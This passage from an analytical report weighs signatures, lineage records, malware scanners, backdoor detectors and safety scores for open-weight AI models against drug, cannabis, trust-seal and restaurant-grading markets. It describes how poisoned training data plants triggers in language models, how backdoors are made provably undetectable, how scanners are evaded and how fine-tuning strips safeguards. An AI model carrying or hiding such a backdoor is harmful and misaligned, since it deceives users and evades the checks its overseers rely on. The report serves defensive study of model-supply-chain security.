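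The vendors who moved from Evolution to Agora also had recognisable keys, but their prices still fell for a time, so a key preserved only part of a reputation. Some later markets tried to preserve more. Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market* reports that Archetyp encouraged vendors from closed markets to re-establish their reputations with signed proof of who they were.

Keeping a key could also be dangerous, since police could use it to connect a vendor's accounts. In *Lost in the Dream?*, van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) examined 220 vendors who joined Dream Market in the two months around the closure of AlphaBay and Hansa. They could trace 131 of them to one or both of those markets, and about two-thirds of those had kept both their username and key. Of the other 89, some were presumably new to the trade, while others may have given up a good reputation to avoid arrest.

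A vendor who had cheated customers could discard a key as easily as a pseudonym, so optional proof of identity doesn't solve the problem of easily replaced pseudonyms. Optional signatures on models have the same weakness. As long as most honest publishers don't sign their models, an attacker can leave out a signature without raising much suspicion.

### Compressed and retrained copies

Even users who check signatures often run files that the original publisher didn't sign. Many people run quantised models, which are copies compressed by storing each parameter less precisely, for example with 4 bits instead of 16. Quantising changes the file and therefore its hash, so the original signature no longer applies. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but their signature proves only who made it, not that they compressed the original faithfully. A dishonest copier could add a backdoor and sign the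 result.

A user could test a copy by repeating the compression and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether publishers provide enough information to do this for 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. For 148 of them, the uncompressed model and any calibration data were available, though sometimes only for the parent of a retrained model. Nineteen model cards named the version of the compression software. None of the 198 recorded all the details of how that software had been built, which can affect the result.

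These details matter because processors round numbers differently. Some multiply two numbers, round the result, add a third number and round again, while others round only once at the end. The small difference can lead the software to choose different compression settings for a group of parameters. Two honest people can therefore compress the same model and get different files, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

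Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate eight compressed files from one publisher, using only what the model cards disclosed. One matched the original exactly. After they supplied the exact compression level for each part of the model and used a suitable build of the software, seven matched. On the machines they tested, a single software setting removed most of the rounding differences with almost no loss of quality. This publisher shares more than many others, so the success rate could be lower elsewhere. But the problem looks fixable. Debian, a free operating system, is a precedent, as independent rebuilders can now reproduce over 96% of its packages.

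Until publishers record these details, a verifier must decide how much difference to tolerate. In Liu and Tsai's tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, someone could make small changes to about 0.2% of the parameters (about three million) without exceeding normal variation. Those changes were spread evenly, which is probably a poor way to plant a backdoor, but their statistical test also failed to detect a targeted edit. They therefore recommend requiring an exact match.

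Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, is harder to verify because it is supposed to change the parameters. The new publisher can sign the result and name the original, but outsiders would have to repeat the training to confirm the connection exactly. Liu and Tsai couldn't exactly reproduce the calibration data for one small model, a much simpler calculation, even with the same text and software version.

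### Lineage records

A lineage record states which base model a publisher started from, what data they trained it on and what they changed. If somebody finds a fault, the record shows which other models may have inherited it. Nguyen and colleagues used Hugging Face's records to find 24 models fine-tuned from lxyuan/distilbert-student, the text classifier that Protect AI had flagged. Some had inherited its unsafe file format.

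Such a search finds only the descendants whose publishers named the parent, and many records are missing or unclear. In *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, Stalnaker examined 760,460 models in July 2024. In 16,477 cases, a publisher named the base model but not its owner. One such name, "roberta-base", usually refers to a popular model from Facebook, but 39 other models had the same name. Another 2,501 references matched no model Stalnaker could find, and 675 models listed themselves as their own base.

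Records of training data were worse, with 34,159 references that matched no public dataset on the hub. Some of these datasets were probably private or hosted elsewhere. Hugging Face gives every model and dataset a permanent identifier that would prevent much of the confusion, but Stalnaker found nobody using one to name a base model or dataset. The hub has grown more than fourfold since then, so the proportions may have changed.

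These counts cover only visible mistakes. The records don't show how many publishers left out a parent model, or named a false one to make a model look respectable. Sharif, who proposed a standard for certifying each stage of a model's history, points out that the common formats for recording lineage include no cryptographic verification. A signature on the record would prove who made the claims and that nobody had changed them, but the claims could still be false.

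### A backdoored model that passes every check

Suppose a company trains a coding model that inserts a security hole whenever a request mentions a certain bank. An employee may have planted the training examples that caused this, or the company may have downloaded them as part of a dataset. Either way, the backdoor is already in the finished files before anyone calculates their hash.

The company signs the backdoored model through Sigstore. A careful user downloads the files, enters the company's identity, and finds that the hashes match, the signature is valid and the log entry exists. The lineage record correctly names the base model and the datasets. The user pins the version and gets the same backdoored model every time. If they run a compressed copy, they can recreate it exactly and confirm that the copier faithfully compressed a model that was already backdoored.

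All these checks gave correct results, but none tested what the model does. Ordinary software has had the same problem. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the model-signing specification, cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which backdoored code went undetected for months partly because it carried a valid signature.

The signature becomes more useful once somebody discovers the backdoor. Users can compare hashes to find out whether they have the affected files, and the company can't easily blame an impostor. In the honesty condition, this makes it more likely that a company caught cheating loses its business. It doesn't make detection more likely, and the low chance of detection is the main weakness in the case of a backdoor.

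### Support for the four safety properties

Provenance is best as evidence of a model's identity. Someone who checks the original files against the right publisher's key can be very confident that the model is the one named on the page. For a compressed copy, that confidence depends on either recreating the file or trusting whoever made the copy.

Signatures support safe loading only indirectly. A valid signature rules out malware added after signing, but the signer could have included malware before then. Users still have to decide whether the publisher is honest and competent, and a signature from an unknown account does almost nothing to help them decide. Signatures have the same limit for hidden behaviour, which even an honest publisher may not know about.

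A model with verified provenance may still help its user harm others. A publisher can sign an uncensored model and document its lineage perfectly. The signature would mainly benefit people who want such a model, by proving that their copy was genuine.

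## Controlled tests: can scanning and evaluation find a bad model?

Hugging Face holds a copy of every model it offers, so it can test them all, whereas a drug-checking laboratory can test only the samples people send in. What a test can find depends on where the fault is. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code, which malware scanners can look for, from poisoning, which hides unwanted behaviour in the parameters during training.

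### Why loading a model can run code

To use a model, a program needs the model's parameters and its design, meaning the calculations that use those parameters. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of storing the design. Code-based formats, such as pickle, store it as runnable instructions. Data-based formats describe it in a fixed vocabulary, and the user's own software rebuilds the model from that description. Safetensors files leave the design out, so they need neither method.

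The design then has to come from a software library or from the developer. Libraries include the common designs, but a developer who invents a new one usually publishes Python code alongside the parameters. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found signs of such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. The share was 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, two other hubs. The study counted any repository with a telltale tag or file name, so some of these models may load without the extra code.

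A cautious user could therefore refuse to run publishers' code and still choose from more than 98% of the hub. But the exceptions include some important models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which the study gives as an example of a model with custom code.

A data-based format doesn't guarantee safety either. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in loading software marketed as secure. Each flaw let a malicious file run any command on the user's machine. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a toolkit for building models, even though that mode is meant to block such attacks. The researchers also surveyed people who work with models and found that security-themed names and documentation led them to trust these settings more than was warranted.

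### What malware scanners catch

Hugging Face runs an antivirus program on every upload, checks pickle files for suspicious functions, and shows results from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. Most of these tools inspect model files and do little to check the Python code published alongside them. When Siddiq and colleagues ran several scanners on the repositories with custom code, the scanners reported nothing in the code that would run when a model loaded. That is weak evidence that the code was clean, since the scanners mostly check other files. A general-purpose checker for Python code found at least one weakness in 7.7% of the repositories, but 78% of its findings concerned a minor coding habit.

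Most model scanners read a file without running it and check it against a list of dangerous functions. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built ModelShield, which instead loads and runs each model in isolation and records what it does to the computer. They tested ModelShield and several other scanners on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files from an earlier study. They also searched 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between late March and early May 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, and they checked how many of these the other scanners caught.

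| Scanner | Known malicious files caught (of 84) | False alarms (of 252) | Malicious models on the hub caught (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught 94% of the known files but only 56% of the malicious models on the hub. The known files are probably easier to catch because the scanners' developers have had time to learn from them. Fickling got a strange result in the first test because it couldn't read the format of many of the files.

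The last column favors ModelShield because it covers only the 41 models that ModelShield found. In a fairer comparison, Ali and Case ran the other four scanners on 10,000 of the models. The scanners flagged 565 in total, of which only eight turned out to be malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of those eight. ModelShield can report only harm that happens while it is monitoring a model. This explains most of its 37 misses in the first test, since 23 of the missed files did nothing harmful when they ran, and many just printed a message.

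Attackers can evade scanners. Ali and Case tested scanners against 29 published evasion techniques. None of the four scanners that read files without running them caught all 29, but ModelShield did.

About 70 of every 71 warnings on those 10,000 models were false alarms. Developers who see many false alarms will probably start to ignore warnings, which may partly explain why Nguyen and colleagues found so many projects still using flagged models.

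The number of dangerous models also depends on what counts as dangerous. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, including the fake Qwen2 from March. Two in 105,000 is about 1 in 52,000, which is close to Düzgün's 1 in 45,000. The agreement may be luck, because the two searches looked for different things.

Running every model need not take much computing power. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and one copy could process about 4,900 models a day. At that speed, 23 copies could process Hugging Face's 3.27 million repositories in a month. The largest models would need extra work, since the tests excluded files over 5 gigabytes. Hubs can therefore test nearly all their models for safe loading, while a drug-checking laboratory tests only a few hundred samples.

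### How little poisoned data it takes

An attacker can backdoor a model by data poisoning, which means adding documents to the training data that teach the model to misbehave when its input contains a trigger. Developers take much of that data from the public web, where an attacker can publish or edit pages.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of a model's training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data to make the model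 produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly one document in 620,000 was poisoned, so nobody could realistically find the poisoned documents by reading samples of the data.

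The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, and it would be more of a nuisance than a danger. But when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only if a trigger was present, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

The figure of 250 does not hold in every case. Further training on clean text weakened another of the backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoning changes during training and depends on its size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined a milder attack that uses public discussions to make a model favour one name over another. After the researchers trained the models to follow instructions, the smallest kept about 40% of the effect, but those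 with 709 million or 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15%. The effects of some poisoning may therefore fade before release, especially in larger models. An attacker who fine-tunes a model and publishes it directly avoids this problem, because nobody else trains it afterwards.

### Why users have nothing to report

A backdoored model can perform well on ordinary tasks. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested poisoned models on ordinary requests to write computer commands. After the usual later stages of training, the models performed as well as clean ones and produced the attacker's output in 0.0% of cases. On a second set of requests, which resembled the triggered ones but lacked the trigger, they produced it in at most 0.06% of cases.

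Satisfied users of a backdoored model would be telling the truth in their reviews, which is why the absence of a backdoor is a credence good. If the trigger appears by chance in one of every million requests, a tester who tries 10,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of setting it off. A million requests from ordinary users would set it off about once, but the user would have to recognise what had happened, and a security hole in generated code looks much like an ordinary mistake. If the trigger is a long secret phrase, nobody except the attacker is likely to type it.

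Retraining a backdoored model may not help either. Anthropic's "sleeper agent" experiments found in 2024 that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). Detection therefore has to use something other than the model's answers to ordinary questions.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Any detector has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company could plant a backdoor and secretly sell applicants a service that changes a few insignificant digits in their forms so that the model approves them.

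In the simplest version, a classifier h gives each input x one of two answers, +1 or −1. A dishonest trainer supplies a different classifier, h′, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

h′(x′) = −h′(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure without the key can tell h′ from an honestly trained classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results, which differ in what the person checking the model can see.

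The first result covers any classifier, but assumes that the checker can only submit inputs and read the answers. The backdoor uses a digital signature, the same technique that publishers use to prove a model's origin. The altered classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, which only the key holder can produce. If forging signatures is infeasible, so is finding even one input on which the altered and original classifiers disagree. This guarantee doesn't hold against a checker who can read the parameters, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

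The second result does cover that situation, but only for two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, which pass data through randomly chosen waves before a simple classifier is fitted, and the other is a neural network with a single hidden layer. The trainer follows the prescribed method on honest data and tampers only with the method's initial random numbers. Even a checker with the finished model and all the training data can't find the backdoor efficiently. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The proof for the neural network relies on a different problem that researchers also believe is hard.

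These theorems don't apply directly to language models, which are far more complicated, and they don't show that every backdoor is hard to find. The paper suggests that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable. But the results do mean that no one can promise a good enough scanner will find every backdoor in every kind of model.

One remedy is to verify the training instead of the finished model, for example by having the customer or several independent parties supply the random numbers used in training. This works best if the customer has already specified the training method, so it would be of little use to someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the trigger, but only if the attacker hasn't prepared for the noise. A few rounds of extra training may also fail, because the signature-based backdoors can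 survive them.

### How detectors do on ordinary backdoors

Real attackers may use cruder methods than those in the theorems, and detectors can find many crude backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. A backdoored model often responds by repeating text it memorised in training, including poisoned examples.
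2. It collects phrases that recur in the output.
3. It puts each phrase in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model largely ignores the question, its answers vary less, and they differ sharply from its normal ones.
4. It checks whether the most suspicious phrases really do change the model's behaviour.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model produce a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But that sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18. Even a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag tens of thousands of models on Hugging Face.

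Detectors also tend to do worse when people other than their developers test them. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two from 2025, BAIT and ICLScan, and both found fewer backdoors than their developers had reported. On poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, BAIT found 77%, ICLScan 42%, and the Microsoft scanner 83%.

Microsoft's scanner depends on the model repeating its poisoned training data, which the model may not always do. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about fiction, such as Harry Potter, instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The scanner prompts models differently, so this wasn't a full test of it. Microsoft also acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

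Users who have a trusted original can compare it with the modified copy. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) trained versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, to write code that contacts the wrong server when a trigger is present. A script produced a one-page summary of how each version's parameters differed from the original's, and a language model read it along with a description of the intended changes. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones.

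It did much worse on other designs. It found none of 48 backdoors in adapters, which modify a model through a small set of added numbers, and none of 12 backdoors that changed a single character in a server's address. It caught only 2 of 16 harmful changes of different kinds that another AI model suggested.

A second method, which compared how the original and modified models handled six ordinary tasks, worked better. It caught 46 of the 47 full models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The backdoor training had made the wrong address slightly more likely even without the trigger. Users wouldn't notice this from reading the answers, but a program can detect it by comparing the probabilities. Bulut didn't test either method against attackers who know about it and try to defeat it.

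*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives some idea of what such attackers could achieve. Its method identified part of the trigger from the parameters alone in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. In eight models trained to resist the method, the trigger still stood out in some part of the model but no longer ranked first overall.

A recovered trigger is strong evidence of a backdoor, because anyone can type the phrase into the model and see what happens. A clean result is much weaker evidence, because it rules out only the kinds of backdoor the detector can find. Most of these experiments also used small models with backdoors that the researchers had planted themselves. The largest model in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models. The detectors' success rate against a capable attacker's backdoors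 is therefore unknown.

### Safety scores

Most users can't run these tests, but they could consult a score from somebody who has. Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, produced an early example. According to SecurityWeek's *New Scoring System Helps Secure the Open Source AI Model Supply Chain*, the company rates models on Hugging Face for security, activity, popularity and quality. The security rating is based partly on scans of the model files and any example code for malicious content.

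The score therefore partly repeats the hub's own reputation signals. The fake Privacy Filter's 244,000 downloads would presumably have raised its popularity rating. George Apostolopoulos, an engineer at Endor Labs, told SecurityWeek that the main purpose is to identify low-reputation models, which are the most likely to be malicious. Flagging those models may be a sensible precaution against unknown accounts, but a high score isn't independent evidence that a popular model is safe.

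Who pays for a score also matters. Endor Labs sells to companies that use other people's software, so it has little reason to inflate publishers' scores. A publisher who paid for a rating could choose the most lenient tester and keep bad results private. But people who download free models may not want to pay for a score, and free scores tend to come from companies advertising a scanner. Those companies have more reason to look for malware than to check how a model behaves after someone modifies it.

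### Whether a score survives fine-tuning

Even an accurate safety score applies only to the version tested. *SafeGene* (2026) measured how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded before and after ordinary fine-tuning, across five model families and four tasks. The average success rate rose from 32% to 40%, although nobody had tried to weaken the safeguards. A company that adapts a well-rated model to sort its customers' emails could therefore make it less safe without knowing it.

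Deliberately removing a model's safeguards is cheap even without a tool such as Heretic. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) estimates that it takes a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can therefore only make removal harder.

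Chae and colleagues propose a safety card stating that its results apply only to one release, and that anyone who publishes a modified version must supply new results. Energy Control gave darknet buyers a similar warning about its reports. The rule is sound, but it would require a lot of testing. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 labelled derivatives of four small models. Their publishers include hobbyists who may not have the money or desire to test them.

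Some of a model's properties should survive further training better than others. Casper and colleagues report that a model is harder to train on a dangerous subject if its developer removed most of that subject from the original training data, because the user then has to teach it the missing knowledge. Removing examples of bad conduct, such as toxic language, seems to have a less lasting effect. The evidence is mixed even for dangerous knowledge. Two studies found that filtering substantially reduced what models knew about biological threats, but another found it ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

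A more useful score would measure the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning, which is how *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends judging open-weight models. Testers would remove a model's safeguards, then measure how much the modified model helps with, for example, a cyberattack. One test could cover a whole family of derivatives, because it measures what the original can be turned into. The result would hold only against attackers with no more skill, data or computing power than the testers, and it could become outdated as methods improve.

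Testing would also have to come before release. When OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o too eager to please, it was able to go back to the previous version because it ran the model on its own servers. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b because users have their own copies. Casper and colleagues counted over 3 million downloads of that model a month.

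## Field studies of regulated and certified markets

If a law required developers to test open-weight models before release, downloaders could rely on an official check as well as likes and signatures. But official checks fail too, so a fair comparison with reputation systems needs evidence of what regulators and certifiers have achieved.

### Licensed medicines

Medicines have some of the strictest rules on strength. US standards typically require a tablet to contain 90% to 110% of the dose on its label. Australian police could check only six darknet purchases against an advertised strength. All six would have failed the US standard, with 42% to 89% of the advertised strength.

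Such a limit protects patients only where somebody enforces it. The World Health Organization estimated in 2017 that about one in ten medicines in low- and middle-income countries was substandard or falsified. Many of these countries have laws on medicine quality but too few inspectors and laboratories.

The medicines faced a much harder test than the darknet drugs, so their one-in-ten failure rate is not directly comparable with Energy Control's first-year results, in which 91% of samples contained the expected drug. A tablet with the right drug in the wrong amount counts as substandard, whereas Energy Control's match rate ignored strength.

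### Legal cannabis

Legal cannabis is a closer comparison. Canada and many US states now allow sales of a drug that people once had to buy illegally. They require laboratory tests before it is sold and labels that state the amount of THC, the main intoxicating ingredient.

Researchers at Health Canada, which regulates the Canadian market, compared 50 legal products with 50 illegal samples that police had seized. Fiering, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative analysis of metals, pesticides, mycotoxins, microbial contaminants and THC potency*, report large differences in contamination:

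| Fault | Legal samples | Illegal samples |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticides detected | 4% | 94% |
| Mould toxins detected | 0% | 12% |
| Microbe count above the European limit | 6% | 55% |
| Yeast and mould above the European limit | 6% | 73% |

The two legal products with pesticides contained only traces, while the illegal samples contained 3.4 different pesticides on average. Smokers can't see or taste a trace of pesticide, so ratings probably wouldn't reflect it.

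Seized cannabis may differ from what most people who buy illegally smoke, but the choice of samples alone can't easily explain a gap of 4% to 94%. The study doesn't show how regulation compares with a good rating system, because nobody recorded whether the illegal sellers had ratings. The legal products had contaminants too, with ten of the 50 exceeding at least one European limit on microbes. The highest chromium level in a legal product was about three times the highest in an illegal sample.

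The labels were much less accurate about strength. Only 26 of the 50 legal products contained at least 80% of the THC they claimed, and ten contained less than 70%. The legal products still did better than the six darknet purchases, only one of which reached 80% of its advertised strength, but they fell far short of the standard for medicines.

American studies have found similar problems. For *Uncomfortably high* (2023), Schwabe, Johnson and colleagues bought 23 samples of cannabis flower from ten Colorado shops. In 16 of them, THC was more than 15% below the figure on the label, or below the lowest figure where the label gave a range. *Evaluation of dispensaries’ cannabis flowers for accuracy of labeling of cannabinoids content* covered 107 samples from Colorado, Oregon and California and found only 32 within 20% of the label. *Commercial cannabis product testing* covered 74 products in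 Colorado, where the law lets the label differ from the contents by up to 15%, and also found that labels overstated strength.

None of these studies used a random sample of the market. THC can also break down in storage, as *Commercial Cannabis Product Testing* points out, so some products may have matched their labels when the laboratory tested them. However, there is good evidence of irregularities in the laboratories' own results, which storage can't explain.

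### Laboratories that compete for growers

Many shops in Washington state and Nevada wanted cannabis flower with at least 20% THC. The threshold has no biological meaning, so honest testing should produce about as many results just above 20% as just below it. Zoorob (2021) checked this in *The frequency distribution of reported THC concentrations of legal cannabis flower products*, using about 143,000 results from Washington and 56,000 from Nevada. The number of results jumped at the threshold by about 17% in Washington and 43% in Nevada.

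Growers could have caused the jump by breeding or selecting plants to reach 20%. To test this, Zoorob compared Washington's largest laboratory with two whose licences the state had suspended for testing irregularities, using only growers who had sent samples to both the largest laboratory and a suspended one. The jump was 2% at the largest laboratory, which could easily be chance, and 52% at the suspended ones. This is strong, though circumstantial, evidence that the laboratories were responsible.

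The likely reason is that growers choose the laboratory and pay for the test. *Cannabis testing in Oregon shows inflated THC numbers* (Hernandez, 2025) is an interview with Teresa Carr, who investigated the laboratories for the magazine Undark. In Carr's example, a pound of cannabis sells for $500 more at 25% THC than at 20%. One grower in Oklahoma told Carr of legally sending the same product to several laboratories and using the best result.

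Lenient cannabis testing laboratories gained customers. Undark analysed state records and found that Oregon laboratories that reported unusually high THC gained market share, as did a Massachusetts laboratory that passed an unusually high share of samples for mould. Cannabis Science and Technology (2025) describes the same pattern in Washington, where some of the laboratories that had gained business eventually had to close.

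Reputation works against the consumer here. A laboratory's repeat customers are the growers, so a reputation for strict results reduces its future income. MJBizDaily's *Marijuana lab-testing analysis finds routine THC inflation, data manipulation* describes consumers choosing the flower with the highest THC figure. Shops then buy what sells, and growers look for a laboratory that will report a high figure. Consumers might correct this by refusing cannabis from lenient laboratories if they could tell which ones were lenient.

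The legal requirement can make this worse. If testing were voluntary, a laboratory that nobody trusted might have no customers. But when the law requires a certificate, growers will pay for one whether or not anyone trusts it.

The problem extends beyond strength. Erickson reports in Chemical & Engineering News that laboratories say they have evidence of competitors overlooking mould and pesticides. Canada's good results on pesticides may therefore not carry over to every US state.

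Penalties would have to be large to outweigh the profits from false labels. Suppose a grower labels 100 pounds of cannabis as 25% THC when it is really 20%. At the prices Carr quotes, the grower earns an extra $50,000. If regulators catch one false label in 20, cheating is profitable on average unless the punishment costs the grower more than about $1 million. Losing a licence might cost that much, but a modest fine wouldn't.

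Regulators can also improve their chances of catching cheats. Oregon sent secret shoppers to buy products and found that nearly three-quarters contained less THC than the label stated. Honest errors would be too high about as often as too low, so only about half should have fallen short. Oregon opened a state laboratory in late 2024 that can make surprise audits, and Oklahoma was preparing to open its own in 2025. *Peer-review Blinded Assay Test (P-BAT)* proposes that laboratories test one another's samples blind, which would make it harder for a laboratory to favour a client.

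Carr still considers legal cannabis far safer than illegal cannabis, partly because some products that fail testing end up on the illegal market. If so, people who buy illegally get some of the products that regulation keeps out of shops, which widens the safety gap between the two markets.

### Private trust seals

Private certifiers face the same conflict of interest without a regulator to check them. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, which charged sites up to $7,999 a year to certify that they met its privacy standards. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

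The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that examined websites with automated programs. The programs entered a new email address in each sign-up form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware. Edelman, who was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, used its results for about half a million popular sites. Of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one.

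Almost 95% of the certified sites were therefore fine, but so were more than 97% of the others. A seal is good news about a site only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

meaning that trustworthy sites are more likely to have one. In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones did. A user who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

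Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, meaning that the operators of untrustworthy sites are the most eager to apply. A seal is valuable to a site that users might suspect but adds little for a famous shop. Careful checks would turn away many of the bad applicants, but if the certifier mostly accepts what applicants say about themselves, dishonest sites can get the seal as easily as honest ones.

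The decline seems to have been gradual. Edelman checked how SiteAdvisor later rated the sites on old TRUSTe member lists. It rated none of the 28 members from January 1998 as untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members from January 2006. The early members gave the seal a good reputation, and later ones could profit from it until users noticed the change.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of these findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. But a site could meet all of TRUSTe's privacy rules and still send its users hundreds of emails a week. The seal may have accurately shown that a site followed those rules while misleading users who took it as general approval.

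TRUSTe also rarely punished its members. Edelman reports that TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints over about three years and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. In 2014 TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had skipped promised yearly rechecks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. It paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed recheck.

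BBBOnLine, a stricter seal run by the Better Business Bureau, may have done better. It required applicants to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the data (1%) were untrustworthy. But this advantage wasn't statistically significant. When Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimated advantage became a disadvantage, which wasn't significant either.

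Careful checking was also slow. When Edelman was writing, BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It later closed the programme to new applicants. That kind of review would be even harder to provide for a hub with over 3 million models.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County employed its own restaurant inspectors and sent them at random times, so restaurants couldn't shop around for a lenient one. Until 1998, the results mostly stayed in the county's files. Customers could ask to see them but rarely did.

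In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Two months later, inspectors started giving each restaurant a card for its window showing an A, B or C, or the numerical score if it was below 70 out of 100. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card immediately, while others left it optional for a time.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used this change to study what happens when customers learn something they couldn't see before. They compared inspection scores and revenue at 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, before and after the county introduced the cards. Average scores rose from about 75 to 90, but the county had also changed how it calculated them. After allowing for that, Jin and Leslie attributed a rise of 4.4 points, or 5.3%, to requiring restaurants to display the cards.

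Customers seem to have taken the grades into account. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change with its hygiene. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C.

The best-known finding, a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-related illness, influenced policy around the world. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that the grades probably didn't cause the fall. Southern California had one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks in the years before grading began. Contamination at a single egg ranch appears to have been the main source, and cases were already falling when the first grade cards went up.

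Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, most of which had escaped the outbreak. Neighbouring Orange County was a better comparison because it had the outbreak but no restaurant grades. Orange County's salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, while Los Angeles's fell by 20%. Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to southern Californian counties that hadn't changed their grading rules and found about the same apparent effect there.

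Jin and Leslie (2019), in their reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, maintain that illness fell relative to central and northern California. They acknowledge that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant, and suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Chains, for example, could have raised their standards everywhere. But that wouldn't explain why the decline began years before the grades, so the outbreak is the more convincing explanation.

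Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but the original study had also used the illness result as evidence that scores rose because kitchens had become cleaner, not only because inspectors had become more generous. Without that evidence, some of the rise in scores could be grade inflation. According to Ho and colleagues, *Fudging the Nudge* found that New York's inspectors differed so much in their judgment that the city's grades were unreliable.

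### Reputation and inspection together

Los Angeles also provides a direct test of what reputation achieved before the grade cards. Jin and Leslie's *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* reports that about a quarter of restaurants already had A-level hygiene. Chain restaurants were cleaner on average, presumably because one bad meal can put a customer off every branch.

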